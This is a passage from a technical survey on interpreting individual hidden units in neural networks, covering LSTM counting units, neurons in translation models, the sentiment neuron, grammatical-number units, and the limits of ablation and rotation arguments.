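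*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) used networks small enough to inspect every unit. At each character, the network had to predict which characters could come next, and a sequence counted as correct only if every prediction was right. An LSTM with one hidden unit learned the task for a single type of bracket. Its cell state moved one way at each opening bracket and back at each closing one. LSTMs with three units were trained in ten separate runs on sequences of up to 50 characters. On sequences of 52 to 100 characters, nine of them made no errors and the tenth made one.

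In a harder task, the sequences mixed six types of bracket. Each type had to balance, but different types could cross, as in "([)]", so the network needed six separate counts. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell states of an LSTM with eight units and found that six of the units each followed the depth of one bracket type.

This is surprising because the network could have mixed the counts across units and still recovered each one, just as the captioning network of Dong and colleagues could have mixed its topics. However, the task was artificial, and the only evidence is plots of a few successful networks.

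The LSTMs had readable units when a task required only counting, which a single unit does easily by adding and subtracting. These units disappeared in the last task, where two types of bracket had to close in the reverse of the order in which they opened. The network had to remember that order, because a sequence like "([)]" was wrong. The best LSTM got 48% of the short sequences right and 1.5% of the long ones. Its cell states moved in complicated patterns that Suzgun and colleagues could describe only as an attempt at some kind of counting.

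Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, by reinforcement learning without concept labels. The network's hidden units form channels, each a grid laid over the board. In some channels, a high value at a square means a box on that square will later move in a particular direction, such as left. The concept is a planned move, which researchers can compare with what the network then does.

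Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that connect these channels. The weights extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from its goal. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can emerge. The weights are stronger evidence than a coloured display because they show how the network computes the values and uses them. But this evidence concerns whole channels, in which many units have the same meaning at different squares, and they call their account of the network partial.

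### Ordinary language and music

Strobelt and colleagues found units much harder to interpret in real data than in artificial bracket data. In text and biological sequences, they rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Units were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved.

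The language model distinguished kinds of phrase through groups of units. When the researchers selected "a very marked improvement" in newspaper text, the closest matches were all noun phrases. They then recorded which units were on during each phrase in a labelled collection, and these patterns largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. A search for a single "noun phrase" unit could easily have missed this.

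Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a different display, RNNVis. They described each unit by the words that change its value most, based on the average change hₜ − hₜ₋₁ over the contexts in which each word appears. Almost every unit changed in response to each word, and a single unit could respond strongly to many words. RNNVis therefore groups units and words into clusters instead of naming each unit.

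Averaging changes can also hide a unit that matches a human concept. Suppose a unit that tracks quotations rises by 1 at the opening mark and falls by 1 at the closing mark. If the text uses the same character for both marks, the average change for that character is zero. The words inside the quotation don't change the unit, so the method would not find what it represents, although colouring a passage by the unit's activation would make its role obvious.

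### Units shared by separately trained translators

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked units by how closely they resembled units in other networks, rather than choosing them by eye. They trained 18 LSTM models on documents from the United Nations. Three models translated English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three reproduced the English. Models with the same output language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. Each model had an encoder and a decoder with two layers of 500 units, and the researchers studied the encoder's top layer.

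The ranking rests on the idea that a unit produced by an accident of one network's training is unlikely to have a counterpart in another. If units in separately trained networks rise and fall together over the same sentences, they probably follow something useful for translation. Bau and colleagues measured this in four ways. The first two use the correlation ρ between unit i and each unit j in another model m:

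MaxCorr(i) = maxₘ maxⱼ |ρ(i, j)|

MinCorr(i) = minₘ maxⱼ |ρ(i, j)|

For each unit, MaxCorr and MinCorr both find the unit in every other model that has the highest absolute correlation with it, so a match may be negatively correlated. MaxCorr then scores the unit by the highest of these correlations and MinCorr by the lowest. For example, suppose unit a has best correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 in two other models, and unit b has 0.7 and 0.6. MaxCorr ranks a first because it has a very close match in one model, while MinCorr ranks b first because it has a fairly close match in both.

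The third method, linear regression, predicts a unit from a weighted sum of all the units in another model. It can detect information that is in a single unit of one model but spread over many units of another. The fourth, SVCCA, compares directions instead of units.

To test whether the shared units matter for translation, the researchers ran the encoder, set some of its units to zero for every word of the sentence, then ran the decoder. The results below are for an English–Spanish model. BLEU here runs from 0 to 100, so 15 points equal 0.15 on the scale used for the captioning networks.

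| Units or directions set to zero | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|
| Top 10% of units (50), by any of the first three rankings | 15 to 20 points |
| Bottom 10% of units (50), by any of the first three rankings | 2 to 3 points |
| Top 1% of directions (5), by SVCCA | 15 points |

The gap between the top and bottom units is large, and Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in other language pairs. This supports the idea that translation depends more on shared units than on unshared ones. It doesn't show what the units mean, since removing 50 important units would damage the translation whether or not anyone could say what they represent. Removing five directions did about as much damage as removing 50 units, so some of the most important information seems to be in combinations of units.

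These rankings need no linguistic labels, so they can find units that nobody thought to look for. One unit responded strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence, as in numbered lists, but not to numbers elsewhere. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) combined a ranking of this kind with a method that uses labels to find the units most relevant to a chosen linguistic property. They tested both methods by ablating units in translation and language models.

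### What the shared units follow

Many of the highest-ranked units tracked a word's position in the sentence. In the English–Spanish model, position explained 92% of the variance of the top unit by MaxCorr, while the identity of the current word explained 10%. The third-ranked unit responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and the current word explained 94% of its variance, compared with 0.7% for position. Bau and colleagues listed the top 20 units or directions from each ranking and described what each appeared to track, mainly by looking at its activity.

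| Ranking | Position | Some other property | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| MinCorr | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| SVCCA (directions) | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The ranking that required each unit to have a counterpart in every other model mostly selected position units. Position is simple to represent and useful to every translation model, so it is natural for networks to share it, but it has little to do with what a sentence means. The "other" properties include punctuation and small groups of words such as "the" and "this". Bau and colleagues mark several of the descriptions as only possible.

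Most of these 20 units have a description, but the 20 make up just 4% of the layer and come from the top of the rankings, so the list doesn't show that most of the 500 units could be named. The researchers listed one of these top units as unknown even though the current word explained 83% of its variance. The unit evidently responded to particular words in a regular way, but the researchers could not see what those words had in common.

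For some concepts, the researchers calculated F1 scores with a simple classifier that used only one unit's value. The best unit for text inside brackets or quotation marks scored between 0.37 and 0.76 in the 15 translation models, with a median of 0.60. An F1 of 0.60 corresponds to an IoU of only 0.43, so even a typical "bracket" unit makes many errors. In 13 of the models, the best unit scored clearly higher than the second-best. In the other two, the best units scored 0.37 and 0.38 and the second-best 0.35 and 0.36. These two networks had no obvious bracket unit, so the same task and architecture don't always produce units for the same concepts.

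A tense unit in one of the English–Arabic models had an F1 of 0.56. It was usually positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. The models received words as sequences of characters, so the unit could have relied on endings such as "-ed", but it also identified "held" as past tense. It was wrongly, though weakly, positive for the nouns "videos" and "punishments", which end in "-s" like the present-tense verb "recalls".

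The other translation models had similar tense units. The closest matches in the French models had absolute correlations of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.18 to 0.51 in the Chinese models and 0.03 to 0.33 in the models that only copied English. Chinese doesn't usually mark tense, and copying a sentence doesn't require knowing its tense. Because all the models read English, this pattern is good evidence that the unit reflects what translation requires and not just regularities in English spelling.

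The best match in the English–Spanish catalogue was a unit for plural nouns, with an F1 of 0.87. The best unit for adjectives scored 0.56, and a unit described as a date detector scored 0.39. Another unit responded to "2015", "7439th" and "10.15", so anyone who had seen its responses only to sentences with years would have mistaken it for a year detector.

### Changing a translation by setting units

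Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translation through individual units. They first chose the encoder units that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. For each word they wanted to change, they set the chosen units to

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is a unit's average for the property they wanted to remove, and μ₂ its average for the one they wanted to produce. If a unit averages −0.4 for the past tense and 0.4 for the present, β = −1 sets it to 0.4, the usual value for the present. With β = −2, the value is 1.2. The researchers tried various settings and counted a success when the corresponding word in the Spanish translation had the desired property.

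| Change | Units set | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| Grammatical gender | 5 | 21% |

The tense results are impressive for a change to one unit out of 500, and at the best setting the translations' BLEU score fell by only about 2 points. Many of the failed attempts partly worked. When the researchers tried to change the present tense to the past, 42% of the words ended up with no tense, and only 8% stayed in the present.

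When Bau and colleagues made "parties" singular in "The interested parties", the article and adjective in the Spanish translation became singular too, changing it from "Las partes interesadas" to "La parte interesada". Stronger settings produced "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. A high success rate at changing one property therefore doesn't guarantee a usable translation.

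Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to change because the network spreads them over more units. The low success rate for gender may also partly reflect how few nouns have a synonym of the other gender. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so changing it often means finding a different noun, as when "cuestiones" became "temas", a masculine word with a similar meaning.

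Some of the settings were also far outside the normal range of an LSTM unit, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The published examples used 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, and the decoder never received such values in training. The results show that the unit can affect the decoder's choice of tense, but not how much that choice depends on the unit in ordinary translation. The Spanish example is more convincing, because setting the unit to 0 was enough to produce the present tense. A further check would be to set random units to equally extreme values and count how often the tense changed.

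### Tests with outside users

People often justify displays of hidden units as a way to help people understand or repair a network. The evaluation of LSTMVis mostly measured interest. Its website had about 5,600 visitors in the first week, and users' comments led to several improvements. Only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of them kept to the examples from the introductory video. Ming and colleagues evaluated RNNVis through case studies and expert reviews. Neither evaluation measured whether people drew correct conclusions about a network.

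In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) paid online workers to judge the features of text classifiers. Most of their experiments used convolutional networks, but they repeated one with bidirectional LSTMs. They trained one set of classifiers on 500 Yelp reviews to recognise positive and negative opinions of restaurants, and another on 100 Amazon reviews to recognise four kinds of product. Each LSTM had 30 hidden units, and the classifier used the highest value each unit reached in a review.

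Workers saw two word clouds for each unit, one showing the words that raised its value most and the other showing the words that lowered it most. They judged which class each cloud suggested, such as positive or negative opinion. Ten workers answered each question, and a unit scored well if their answers agreed with how the classifier used it. The researchers took the ten units with the best scores, ten with middling scores and the ten with the worst, disabled one group at a time, and retrained the final layer. If the workers had understood the units, disabling the best group should have reduced performance the most. The table gives F1 averaged over the classes and over three networks.

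| Features disabled | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, Amazon | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.820 | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten best | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten middling | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten worst | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The workers' ratings predicted which features mattered in the convolutional networks. In the LSTMs trained on Yelp, disabling the ten best units made almost no difference. The Amazon results were closer to what the researchers expected, since the ten worst units mattered least, but the best and middling groups mattered almost equally.

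Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds didn't describe the LSTM units accurately. A cloud shows single words without their order, but an LSTM unit's response to a word can depend on everything before it. Redundancy may also have contributed, because disabling 20 of the 30 units lowered the Yelp score by no more than 0.036.

The workers in this experiment didn't predict the LSTMs' answers or correct their mistakes. In a separate experiment with convolutional networks, workers' votes helped reduce a gender bias. The networks classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and the researchers disabled the features that the workers judged irrelevant, about 11 out of 30. A measure of the difference in false positives between men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163, while F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934. No comparable experiment with a recurrent network seems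 to have been published.

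## Removing a single unit: sentiment and grammatical number

Researchers have used ablation to test two of the best-known matches between units and concepts. Deleting a unit that follows the sentiment of a review barely affected how well a classifier recognised sentiment, but zeroing a unit that stores grammatical number lowered a language model's accuracy to chance on some sentences.

### A unit that follows sentiment

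Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character affects how the hidden units influence one another. Training took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

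The researchers then ran the network over reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. They recorded the cell states after each review's last character and trained a classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of them. During training, they penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that predicted sentiment almost by itself.

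On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this single unit gave the right label 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. A review's sentiment can clearly be read from this unit, and the other units add little once its value is known. But this would also be true if the other units held the same information, so the two accuracies don't establish Radford and colleagues' suggestion that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in this one unit.

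### Setting the unit while the network writes

The network can also write reviews by repeatedly choosing the next character from its own predictions. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote, and published five samples for each setting. The positive samples include "Best hammock ever!" The negative samples describe broken or badly fitting products, but one begins "Great little item." The researchers suggest that such mixtures may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

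They gave no score for this effect, so the samples show that clamping can change the tone but not how often it does. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, later measured it with a reimplementation of the network. They gave the network 1,000 real reviews from each of two websites and had it write 20 new reviews from each review. A separate classifier, which was about 96% accurate on real reviews, judged whether the new reviews kept the original sentiment.

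On Amazon reviews, clamping the unit to the original review's sentiment raised the share of generated texts with that sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% without clamping and 70.1% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Clamping might matter more when the network writes without any starting text, since the real reviews already suggested a tone. Still, these figures are much less impressive than the published samples. The unit was not trained to control the tone of a text, unlike the sentiment cell in the captioner of You and colleagues.

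### Deleting the unit from a classifier

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment unit. They used the network that Radford and colleagues released and trained new classifiers on all its units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies on IMDB and three collections of shorter texts: sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), brief film reviews (MR) and customer reviews (CR).

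| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most did better than a classifier that used only the sentiment unit. If the researchers drew these sets from all 4,096 units, only about 24 of the 1,000 would have contained the sentiment unit, so that unit can't explain why most of the classifiers did better.

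A hundred units can do this even if none of them predicts sentiment well. If each unit were right only 57% of the time and the units made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of all 100 would be right about 92% of the time. Real units share many of their mistakes, which lowers this accuracy, but a trained classifier can raise it by giving more weight to the more accurate units.

### Sufficient but not necessary

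A unit is sufficient for reading a concept if a classifier does well with that unit alone. It is necessary if the classifier does worse without it. Radford and colleagues showed that the sentiment unit is nearly sufficient, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it isn't necessary. Both results can be right because the network represents sentiment more than once.

Each paper draws too strong a conclusion. Donnelly and Roegiest write that the unit doesn't contain all or most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. But by their own figures, assuming guessing is right 50% of the time, the unit alone achieves 98% of the full classifier's improvement over guessing on IMDB and 92% on SST. It would be more accurate to say that the unit contains most of the useful information, and so do the other units taken together.

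Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment also doesn't show whether the recurrent network itself needs the unit. They deleted the unit's value only after the network had finished reading the text. Until then, the unit was still passing its output to the other units at every character, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from it. The researchers also retrained the classifier after each deletion, which let it rely on other units instead. A stricter test would set the unit to zero at every character, then check whether the other units still contained information about sentiment and whether the network still predicted the next character well. Donnelly and Roegiest didn't run this test or examine how deletion affects the reviews the network generates.

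They did find that the final cell states depend heavily on the most recent words, which is a reason to be careful with the label "sentiment". Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence lowered the accuracy of the classifier with all units from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which may differ from the reviewer's overall opinion.

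Newer language models also contain groups of units that can substitute for one another. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that require two steps, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and whose intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small transformers, the model then preferred the intermediate answer.

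Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two subsets with no neurons in common that were each enough to change the answer. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets could easily have taken it for the mechanism behind the answer.

### Two units that store grammatical number

Lakretz and colleagues studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested whether the model still gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They generated test sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and also used a set of sentences from real texts.

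| Sentence | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet… | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car greets… | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boys greet… | 100% | – | – |
| Sentences from real texts | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points. Removing unit 776 harmed accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 harmed it only on those with singular subjects. No other unit had a comparable effect.

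With 600 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about two points, so luck can't explain a drop of 44 points, even with 1,300 units to choose from. Singular subjects also serve as a control, because accuracy on them should have fallen too if removing unit 776 had damaged the model's grammar in general.

### One sentence through the gates

The gates of unit 776 behave much like those in the earlier example of the boy near the cars. In "The boys near the car", the unit stores a strongly negative value at "boys" and keeps it until the verb. Unit 988 takes in little at "boys" because its input gate opens mainly for singular subjects.

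Unlike in the example, the input gate of unit 776 is only partly shut at "near". Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay in closing helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number.

Unit 776 has negative weights to plural verb forms, so its negative output makes them more likely when the output gate opens just before the verb. With an output of −0.8 and weights of −0.5 to "greet" and 0.5 to "greets" (invented numbers), the unit would add 0.4 to the score for "greet" and subtract 0.4 from the score for "greets", multiplying the odds of "greet" over "greets" by about 2.2. Setting the unit to zero removes this contribution.

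### The syntax unit

For this to work, the gates have to hold their values until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track the sentence's structure. They trained a linear model to predict, from the activity of all the hidden units, how many phrases were still open at each word. They chose the words so that this number didn't simply increase with position in the sentence. The linear model explained 85% of the variance on new data and gave unusually large weights to a small group of units.

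One of them, unit 1150, consistently had positive activity from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between, and its activity dropped sharply afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number units were strongly positive and those to their input gates strongly negative, between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average.

With these signs, a number unit can hold the subject's number until the verb and then store a new one. Suppose unit 1150 has an output of 0.8, a weight of 4 to a number unit's forget gate and a weight of −4 to its input gate, and that the gates' other inputs cancel out. The forget gate is then σ(3.2), or 0.96, and the input gate is 0.04, so the number unit keeps nearly all of its value and new nouns barely change it. If the output of unit 1150 falls to −0.5 after the verb, the forget gate drops to 0.12 and the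 input gate rises to 0.88, so the number unit loses most of its old value and can store the number of the next subject.

The evidence from ablation is weaker. Removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing 776 or 988. When Lakretz and colleagues removed the whole group of syntax units, accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun generally fell more than after removing random groups of the same size. For "The boys near the car", this difference was borderline (p = 0.052). The weights and activity are good evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units, but other units may take over when it is removed.

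### Easy sentences use a distributed code

Removing any single unit did little harm to the network's performance on sentences such as "The boys greet the guy". To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues excluded units 776 and 988 and trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from the remaining units. It worked well for the first few words after the subject. At a second noun with a different number, its AUC fell to about 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The classifier was consistently wrong because the remaining units now encoded the number of the latest noun.

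The researchers identified ten of these short-range number units. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. In "The boys greet", both kinds of unit indicate a plural subject, so the network can lose one of them and still choose the right verb. In "The boys near the car", the short-range units indicate the singular and only the long-range unit preserves the plural.

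The long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units outweighed them in these cases. Someone monitoring only unit 776 would therefore have known the subject's number but might still not have predicted the network's mistake.

### Twenty more networks

Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main results after retraining the English network from other random starting weights. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues then studied 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed them cumulatively, starting with the most damaging. For plural subjects followed by singular nouns, average accuracy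 fell to chance after two removals, and every network was at chance before the fourth removal.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit used its gates in much the same way as the English units. But in seven of these, it stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one, instead of specialising in one. Grammatical gender also depended on very few units, and removing three brought average accuracy close to chance.

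The researchers used what they knew about the units to predict a failure. In a sentence such as "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…", the network has to store the number of "son" and "girl" at the same time. If only one or two units store number over long distances, they can't hold both, so the network should get the inner verb ("loves") wrong when the two subjects differ in number.

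As predicted, the network's accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance when another noun separated the verb from its subject. Without such a noun, accuracy was above chance, as expected if the short-range units could help. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but stayed above chance. The successful prediction about the network is strong evidence for the account of the number units because it was tested on intact networks and new kinds of sentences.

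Both Radford and colleagues and the Italian study suggest that LSTM gates may encourage such specialised units, but neither compared networks with and without gates to test this.

### Backup and counterweights

Removing an important unit may have little effect because of redundancy or because other components compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer made another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that such compensation can hide the loss of the original component.

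*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair isn't a response to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, in this case 2. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The smaller drop looks like compensation, although the later neuron is following the same rule as before.

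To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a neuron's signal in steps instead of deleting it. In four transformer models, the backups' contributions mostly changed in proportion to the signal. If backups switched on only after serious damage, their contributions should have stayed flat at first and then jumped. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Whatever the explanation, the drop after an ablation measures how the whole network performs without the unit, which can differ from what the unit contributed when present.

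### What zero means

The value that replaces a unit's activation can also make the results misleading. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any change to an internal component produces a combination of activations that would almost never occur otherwise. The resulting damage may come from this unusual combination and not from the loss of information.

Setting a unit to zero can also make it look informative when its value is constant, as it can in prediction difference maximization. Yavuz found a case of this in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values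 barely varied between questions.

Setting a unit to its average value avoids that mistake but doesn't always do less damage. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their averages.

Removing unit 776 means setting it to zero, which is a fairly natural value for it because it stores little when the subject is singular. Removing it when the subject is plural therefore puts it close to its normal state for a singular subject. A cleaner test would copy its values from "The boy near the car" into "The boys near the car" and check whether the model switched to "greets". This would also show how far unit 776 can change the verb on its own, whereas ablation shows only that the model depends on it. Lakretz and colleagues don't report this test.

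### The choice of test sentences

Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on sentences from real texts by less than 10 points, so Lakretz and colleagues would have missed the unit if they had tested only those sentences, most of which don't have a singular subject followed by a plural noun. They would have missed both number units if they had tested only short sentences.

A network that defaults to singular verbs will do well on singular subjects even after losing every unit that tracks number, so its success on them doesn't prove that a backup exists. When the researchers removed more units from the Italian networks, accuracy on plural subjects fell below chance because the networks now chose the singular verb most of the time. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found with a different method that an LSTM language model relied strongly on such defaults.

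Researchers also need to test tasks that the unit should not affect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the attention heads and larger blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in transformer language models. With one selection method, removing the components chosen for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing those chosen for another task. Removing groups of individual neurons had much more task-specific effects. For the LSTM, the contrast between singular and plural subjects is some evidence of specificity, but Lakretz and colleagues don't report whether removing unit 776 harmed anything besides agreement.

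### Removing units from large language models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used ablation to study 67 grammatical phenomena in seven large language models. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to select the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two. They then set these units to zero and tested the model on 500 new pairs.

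Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. One percent of the units was 675 to 1,310 units, depending on the model, whereas removing a single LSTM unit had lowered accuracy by up to 44 points. The comparison is rough because Lakretz and colleagues chose units by how much damage their removal caused and used sentences designed to reveal that damage.

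The advantage over random units shrank when Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed more units or changed the replacement value.

| Units removed | Replacement value | Loss, selected units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 1% | Average activity | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

The average in the second row was taken over all units and layers, so it wasn't each removed unit's own average. That may explain why removing random units did so much more damage in this test.

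Agreement in a transformer can nevertheless depend on few neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the signal for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They measured necessity and sufficiency separately, with G as the model's average preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, in log probability:

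necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_average is the preference after the researchers replace the neurons' values with their averages. G_swapped is the preference after they instead insert the values from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number, and G_other is the preference when the model processes that other sentence. If G is 4 and G_average is 1, necessity is 0.75. If G_swapped is −2 and G_other is −4, sufficiency is (4 + 2) / (4 + 4), also 0.75. The swap keeps each neuron within its normal range and tests whether the group can change which verb the model prefers.

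*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports an even smaller group, six neurons that help a model use "an" before a vowel. Removing them substantially changed the model's predictions. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of 86,016 in the same six layers, largely preserved the predictions while the neurons in the other layers were still working. Within those six layers, the six neurons were therefore necessary and close to sufficient for most of the prompts.

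## Whether single units are the right thing to align

Anyone who labels a hidden unit assumes that individual units are a good place to look for concepts. The main alternative is that networks store concepts as directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. A single unit is then only one of infinitely many directions. Part of this dispute is mathematical, because only some networks would produce exactly the same outputs if their units were mixed together.

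### Mixing the units of a linear network

Without tanh, the simplest recurrent network becomes linear:

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ

yₜ = V hₜ

Here yₜ is the output and V is a table of output weights. Now replace h with Rh, where R is any matrix that has an inverse. Every output stays the same if the weights change to

W′ = R W R⁻¹, U′ = R U, V′ = V R⁻¹

because R⁻¹ undoes the mixing each time the network uses its state.

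Take the dog unit a and the grass unit b from the captioning example again, this time with a memory. At each step, a keeps 90% of its value, b keeps 50%, and each adds its own input:

aₜ = 0.9 aₜ₋₁ + dogₜ

bₜ = 0.5 bₜ₋₁ + grassₜ

Rotating the two units by 45 degrees gives p = (a − b)/√2 and q = (a + b)/√2, which follow these rules:

pₜ = 0.7 pₜ₋₁ + 0.2 qₜ₋₁ + 0.71 dogₜ − 0.71 grassₜ

qₜ = 0.2 pₜ₋₁ + 0.7 qₜ₋₁ + 0.71 dogₜ + 0.71 grassₜ

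If the output is a score for "dog", the original network reads it from a, while the rotated network computes it as 0.71p + 0.71q.

| Step | Input | a | b | p | q | Dog score in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | grass | 0.9 | 1 | −0.07 | 1.34 | 0.9 |
| 3 | nothing | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

At the second step, p is almost zero, although the dog score is 0.9. Every other angle also gives an equivalent network, so training that only reduces output errors does not favor a and b.

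A penalty on squared weights also wouldn't favor one network over the other, since the squared recurrent weights add up to 1.06 in both. A penalty on absolute weights would favor the original network, where they total 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the other.

### Why tanh and gates single out units

Tanh acts on each unit separately, so mixing units before tanh can give a different result from mixing them after. If two units have inputs of 2 and 0, applying tanh and then rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.68 for both units, but rotating first gives 0.89. With inputs of 0.2 and 0, either order gives about 0.14, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. Units can therefore mix almost freely only if they stay close to zero.

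Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, state that if two networks with one hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function and neither has redundant units, they have the same number of units and differ only in the order and signs of those units. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or if another unit has the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A network with two units, neither redundant, therefore has only eight equivalent versions, whereas the linear network has infinitely many.

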